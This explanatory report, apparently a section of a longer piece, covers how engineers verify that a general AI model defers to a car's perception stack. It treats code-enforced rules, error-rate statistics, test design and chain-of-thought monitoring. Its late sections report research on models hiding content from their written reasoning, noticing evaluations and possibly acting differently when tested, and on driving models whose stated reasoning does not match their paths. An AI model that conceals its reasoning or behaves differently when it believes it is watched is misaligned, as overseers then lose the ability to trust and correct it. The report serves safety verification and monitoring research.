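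A hospital could widen a general model's authority over a detector's alarms in the same way as the pilot, with a radiologist first approving each dismissal and later checking only a sample. The pilot differs in that it isn't a perception system and no general model in it overrules a certified component. Acne also suits this approach because a poor choice of cream rarely does lasting harm and the patient can usually tell within weeks whether it is working, whereas a wrongly dismissed brain bleed might harm the patient before the weekly check.

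## How can anyone verify that the general model defers when it should?

Utah's staged pilot works only if somebody can tell when to give the software more authority. For a general model working beside a perception stack, engineers need to verify two separate claims. The first is that the model tends to defer, leaving the stack's output in force when the stack is right, which engineers have to measure from the model's behaviour. The second is that the software around the model makes certain overrides impossible, whatever the model outputs, which engineers can check in the code.

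VeriFuse needs both kinds of check. Its program restores any deleted object that the car's own detector reported, but the VLM can still delete objects detected only from the roadside, and measurement is needed to show how often those are real.

As with a Simplex proof, a guarantee in code survives a change of model. Measurements of the old model's behaviour may not.

### Rules that a program can enforce

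Engineers first have to write the rule exactly. A rule to stop a general model from dismissing obstacles has to require, at a minimum, that every object on the stack's list also reaches the planner, in the same place. If the planner drives over anything labelled as a plastic bag, the rule also has to stop the model from changing labels. If the model can change the planner's speed limit or safety margins, those need their own rules.

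Rules about the order of events are harder to write. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) describes software that checks a language model's plans against such rules before a machine carries them out. RoboGuard does something similar, but in SafePilot a human expert approves each formula first.

One of SafePilot's test rules is that a driver shouldn't go to city B before visiting city A. A language model translates the rule into temporal logic, and an expert reviews the translation. If the expert rejects it, the model tries again. A conventional program turns the approved formula into an automaton, which accepts only sequences of steps that obey the rule. The language model then writes a plan, and a verifier checks the whole plan against the automaton. If a step breaks the rule, SafePilot reports the step and the reason to the model and requests a new plan.

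In another test, a robot arm had to rearrange blocks. The language model planned to stack block 5 on block 3 while block 2 was still on top of block 3. The verifier rejected this plan and accepted the next one. Xu and colleagues used the old models GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the check works the same way however good the model is.

SafePilot guarantees that any plan it outputs obeys the approved formulas, but it reports failure if it can't find such a plan within a set number of attempts. A delivery company planning tomorrow's routes can tolerate this, but a moving car would need a trusted fallback. Like RoboGuard, SafePilot depends on perception. If the software hadn't reported block 2, the faulty plan would have passed.

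The formula can be subtly wrong. In this kind of logic, "not B until A" also requires A to happen eventually, so it rejects a route that visits neither city. If engineers used the same form for "don't pass the school bus until its stop arms fold in", the verifier would reject a safe plan to turn round and take another street. An expert reviewing the formula has to catch such errors.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds weaknesses at every stage of this process. The written rule may not match what its writers intended, and the formal model of the world may be inaccurate. Even if enforcement blocks each unsafe action, the task as a whole may still be unsafe.

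### What to measure

Where the code permits an override, engineers need to know how often the model gets it wrong. In the earlier example, a stack reports 10,000 obstacles, of which 9,000 are real and 1,000 are false alarms. Suppose the general model dismisses 900 of the false alarms and 5 of the real obstacles.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful-override rate | Real obstacles that the model dismissed | 5 of 9,000 (0.06%) |
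| Missed-override rate | False alarms that the model left in force | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Disagreement rate | All reports on which the two systems differed | 905 of 10,000 (9%) |

Safety depends on the share of real obstacles the model wrongly dismisses. It dismissed 1 in 1,800, more than five times the illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000. The developer could still truthfully advertise that 99.4% of the model's overrides were right, because that figure doesn't measure the share of real obstacles dismissed.

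A model that always agreed with the stack would have a wrongful-override rate of zero, but it would leave all 1,000 false alarms uncorrected. Engineers therefore have to report both the wrongful-override rate and the share of false alarms the model leaves uncorrected. If the model can also flag hazards that the stack missed, they need to report how often it raises an alarm at harmless moments and how many of the stack's missed hazards it also misses.

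The disagreement rate is the easiest of these measures to calculate because nobody has to find out which system was right. A company can calculate it on every trip, and a sudden change would be a reason to investigate. A low rate may mean that both systems are accurate, but it may also mean that the general model saw the stack's answer and copied it.

### Qualifying a VLM before it goes into a car

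Mahawatta Dona and colleagues propose that engineers qualify a VLM before deciding whether to use it at all. For each street image, their software compares the VLM's list of objects, *L*, with a list made by people, *G*. It then calculates

(|*L* \ *G*| + |*G* \ *L*|) / |*L* ∪ *G*|,

which is the number of invented and missed objects as a share of everything on either list. A fixed vocabulary and a list of synonyms make the comparison repeatable. GPT-4.5 averaged 41% and GPT-4o 51%, and they listed everything correctly in only 29% and 23% of the images.

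A single score can hide whether a model tends to miss objects or invent them, which matters for deference. GPT-4.5 missed fewer objects than GPT-4o (1,591 against 2,123) but invented more (252 against 154). If the model were allowed only to add hazards, a company worried about needless braking might prefer GPT-4o despite its worse score.

The lists also leave out where the objects are. A VLM that misses one car and invents another would get full marks, because both lists contain the same number of cars. The test doesn't include a perception stack, so it can't measure deference directly. Engineers could add the stack's list, *S*. If the system deleted every object that the VLM didn't mention, the wrongful-dismissal rate would be |(*S* ∩ *G*) \ *L*| / |*S* ∩ *G*|, the share of the stack's correct detections that the VLM left out.

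The team also tried a check that could run in the car, where no human list exists. They asked LLaVA, an open VLM, the same question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the other answers supported the first. This check rejected 98% of the wrong answers but also 92% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy was 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. A car that ignored its VLM whenever the check failed would appear very deferential but would almost never benefit from the VLM. Each response also took about six seconds.

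### Replays, faults, simulations and silent trials

Engineers can start by replaying recorded disagreements between the model and the stack, which takes little effort and lets them test every new version of the model on the same cases. They should also replay scenes on which the old version agreed with the stack, since a new version may disagree there. But a recording doesn't change in response to the model's decisions. If the model would have braked two seconds earlier than the real car did, the rest of the recording shows a situation that would never have arisen.

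In fault injection, engineers deliberately make the two systems disagree. They might delete a pedestrian from the stack's list, add a phantom obstacle or move a parked van two metres, then check whether the general model flags the error. Because they created the fault, they know which system is right. They can also replace the general model's answer with a wrong, late or unreadable one to test whether the arbitration rule contains it. The AEGIS prototype treated unreadable answers as "no hands", which a single such test would have exposed. Engineers should also inject faults that affect both systems at once, such as glare in a shared camera. The method cannot test for faults that engineers have not thought of.

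In simulation, engineers can let an override play out and see whether dismissing an obstacle leads to a crash. They can also stage dangerous events thousands of times without hurting anyone. But simulated roads look and behave differently from real ones, so a model that defers in a simulator may not defer on a street.

A test track falls between a simulator and a public road. *A Hierarchical Test Platform for Vision Language Model (VLM)-Integrated Real-World Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cui et al., 2025) describes a VLM fitted to a real car running Autoware, the open-source driving system. On the track, the researchers can vary the road, weather and traffic, and repeat a near-crash with dummy pedestrians or remote-controlled vehicles to see whether the VLM makes the same decision each time.

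In one case study, Autoware calculated several feasible paths, and a cloud version of ChatGPT-4, acting as the vision-language model (VLM), chose among them. Another module checked the choice against safety constraints before the car moved. This arrangement resembles a rule that prevents the VLM from inventing a path, but the VLM could also change the settings of the steering and speed controllers, so a test of deference would have to cover those too. The VLM also received the detector's results before it answered, so its agreement would be weaker evidence that the detector was right than if it had answered without them.

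Track time limits how much such a platform can prove. If each run took five minutes, 30,000 runs would take 2,500 hours.

Finally, a company can run the general model in ordinary cars without giving it any authority. The software logs the outputs of the stack and the general model, the time of each general-model output, and what the arbitration rule would have done. This tests the model in real traffic and on the car's own computer, including its delays. People then have to label the disagreements, along with a sample of scenes where the systems agreed. As with a replay, this doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted to an override.

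### Why it takes about 30,000 hazards

Suppose a model wrongly dismisses each real hazard with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it makes no such error in *n* hazards is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, statisticians usually ask which *p* would produce that record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

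*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the model makes no errors on 1,000 hazards, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate is still about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to 0.01% would require testing it on about 30,000 hazards without an error. If it makes a few errors, the test has to be longer.

| Wrongful dismissals in the test | Upper bound | Hazards needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,400 |
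| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105,000 |

The company has to choose the test's length in advance. Suppose it plans for 30,000 hazards but extends the test to 47,400 if it sees one error. A model whose true error rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it would get a second chance.

A model also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A model with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would get through 30,000 hazards without an error only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it would do so 74% of the time.

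The time needed to collect enough encounters with a hazard depends on how often it occurs. If 1,000 cars each drive 200 kilometres a day with a general model running but not controlling the car, and each car meets a suitable hazard every 1,000 kilometres, the fleet records 30,000 encounters in 150 days. For a hazard that occurs once in a million kilometres, such as a person lying in the road, recording that many would take more than 400 years.

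### Cases that count for less

The calculation assumes that the test hazards are a fair sample of those the car will meet. Suppose 1% of real hazards are pedestrians at night, and the model dismisses 5% of those and nothing else. It then dismisses 1 in 2,000 real hazards overall, five times the limit. If all the test images come from daytime, as they did in Mahawatta Dona and colleagues' study, the model will dismiss none of the test hazards, however many daytime images the company adds. Testing only difficult cases makes a good model look worse than it would be on the road.

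Repeated pictures of the same obstacle inflate the count. A camera that takes ten pictures a second will take 50 of an obstacle that stays in view for five seconds, so a set of 30,000 such pictures contains only 600 obstacles. If the model tends to make the same decision about every picture of an obstacle, the upper bound is closer to 3/600, or 0.5%, which is 50 times the limit.

Statisticians can correct for partial repetition by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of pictures per obstacle and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on them. With a *ρ* of 0.5, the 30,000 pictures count as about 1,200 independent ones. But a test without errors gives no way to estimate *ρ*, so the cautious choice is to count each obstacle once. The qualification study probably has a mild version of this problem. It drew 1,000 images from Boston, but the dataset has only 1,000 scenes, some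 of them from Singapore, so at least two of the images must show the same scene.

An updated model may fail where the old version succeeded, so the old version's test results don't apply to the new one. A company can replay its 30,000 hazards for each version, which works until engineers use the failures to improve the model. After that, a perfect score may only mean that the model has learned the test, and the company needs new hazards. As with medical devices, the company may not know that a supplier has updated the model.

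### Contracts between layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a way to combine measured behaviour with rules enforced in software. They argue that no single check can make a language-model agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18.

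- The user layer checks the plan before the robot looks at anything. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the present situation. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
- The functional layer checks the robot's movements as they happen.

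Each layer has a contract that guarantees a result with a stated probability if certain assumptions hold. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, all three hold together with a probability of at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2, even if their failures are related. For example, if each layer fails once in 1,000 cases, all three guarantees hold together in at least 99.7% of cases.

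This avoids assuming independence, but it requires a lot of testing. To keep the total below 1 failure in 10,000, each layer could fail only once in 30,000 cases, and showing that would take about 90,000 error-free cases per layer. But engineers who changed one layer could retest that layer alone, as long as its assumptions still held.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that checking a model's words isn't enough, citing a benchmark in which 16 language-model agents scored 68.4% on the safety of what they wrote but only 30.4% on the safety of what they did. Newer agents may do better, but the gap is a good reason to test whether a general model actually defers instead of asking it whether it would.

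The proposal is a position paper, and Bensalem and colleagues list unsolved problems. One is how to estimate the probabilities from cases that aren't independent, such as successive moments of one trip. Another is how to weaken a contract safely when conditions drift from those of the original tests.

### Can a general model's written reasoning explain why it deferred?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model might write, for example, that it left an obstacle on the list because lidar had confirmed it. If such explanations were reliable, engineers could learn why the model deferred in each case, and would need fewer test cases.

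Recent findings on general models give reasons for caution. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models found it hard to control their written reasoning. That was reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily use it to mislead. By December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

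The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models had solved this way would take about six minutes. Deciding whether to trust a lidar detection probably takes much less reasoning, so a model could do it without writing anything down.

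Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models had explicit instructions, the result doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

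AISI also found that, in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. A model that recognises that a hazard is staged might defer more readily than it would on the road. Silent trials on ordinary trips should give it fewer clues that it is being tested, which is another reason to run them.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as OpenAI's models grow more capable. Training may counteract this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it made the reasoning more consistent with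 the output.

### Does a driving model's path follow its reasoning?

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) studied VLAs built for driving rather than the general models AISI tested. They changed a model's written reasoning, kept the camera images the same and measured how far the planned path moved. For example, they changed "nudge left" because of a truck on the right to "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase and compared the rest with the effect of blanking the cameras.

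They also checked whether the unedited path ended on the side named in the model's reasoning. The table gives their results for three models on the same driving events.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 19% | Under 1% |

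(An effect of 100% would equal that of blanking the cameras.)

AutoVLA's path usually matched the direction stated in its text, but rewriting the decision in that text moved the path less than deleting the text did. The text and the path probably matched because both came from what the model had extracted from the images, not because one caused the other. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to a change of meaning, but its path ended on the stated side less than half the time.

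The Alpamayo figures may exaggerate the mismatch. Some of the stated moves were small nudges, and a car that nudges right in a left-hand bend still ends up on the left. The models were also NVIDIA's released research versions, which may differ from the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

In another test, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. The new reasoning text no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the text responds to the scene. But the new path didn't always follow the manoeuvre that the text described.

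Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a model's driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. On 200 scenes, they compared two versions of Alpamayo, one with extra reinforcement learning. The extra training often improved the path even where an annotator judged that the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse, so reasoning can be a poor guide to whether an update has improved the driving.

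Some designs make this separation explicit. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), they produce both the text and the path from shared visual features, but the path does not depend on the text, partly because long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

A monitor can compare the model's stated reasoning with its planned path while the car drives, as in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026). This is difficult because the reasoning refers to things in the scene, such as a stopped truck, while the path is a series of points. A mismatch is worth acting on, such as when the stated plan is to stop for a pedestrian but the path continues at full speed. A match is only weak evidence that the action depends on the reasoning. Foutter and colleagues prove that if it does, the two will always be consistent, but that they can also be consistent when the model chose its action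 some other way.

Consistency is still worth training for. Foutter and colleagues trained a planner to keep its reasoning consistent with the scene and its own actions. On artificial images of rare situations, the planner responded to changes in the scene 1.6 times as well as a leading model.

Engineers can test a stated reason for deferring in the same way. If a model logs lidar confirmation as its reason, they can remove the lidar detection from its input, leave the camera image unchanged and rerun the decision. If the model still defers, the lidar confirmation wasn't necessary for its decision.
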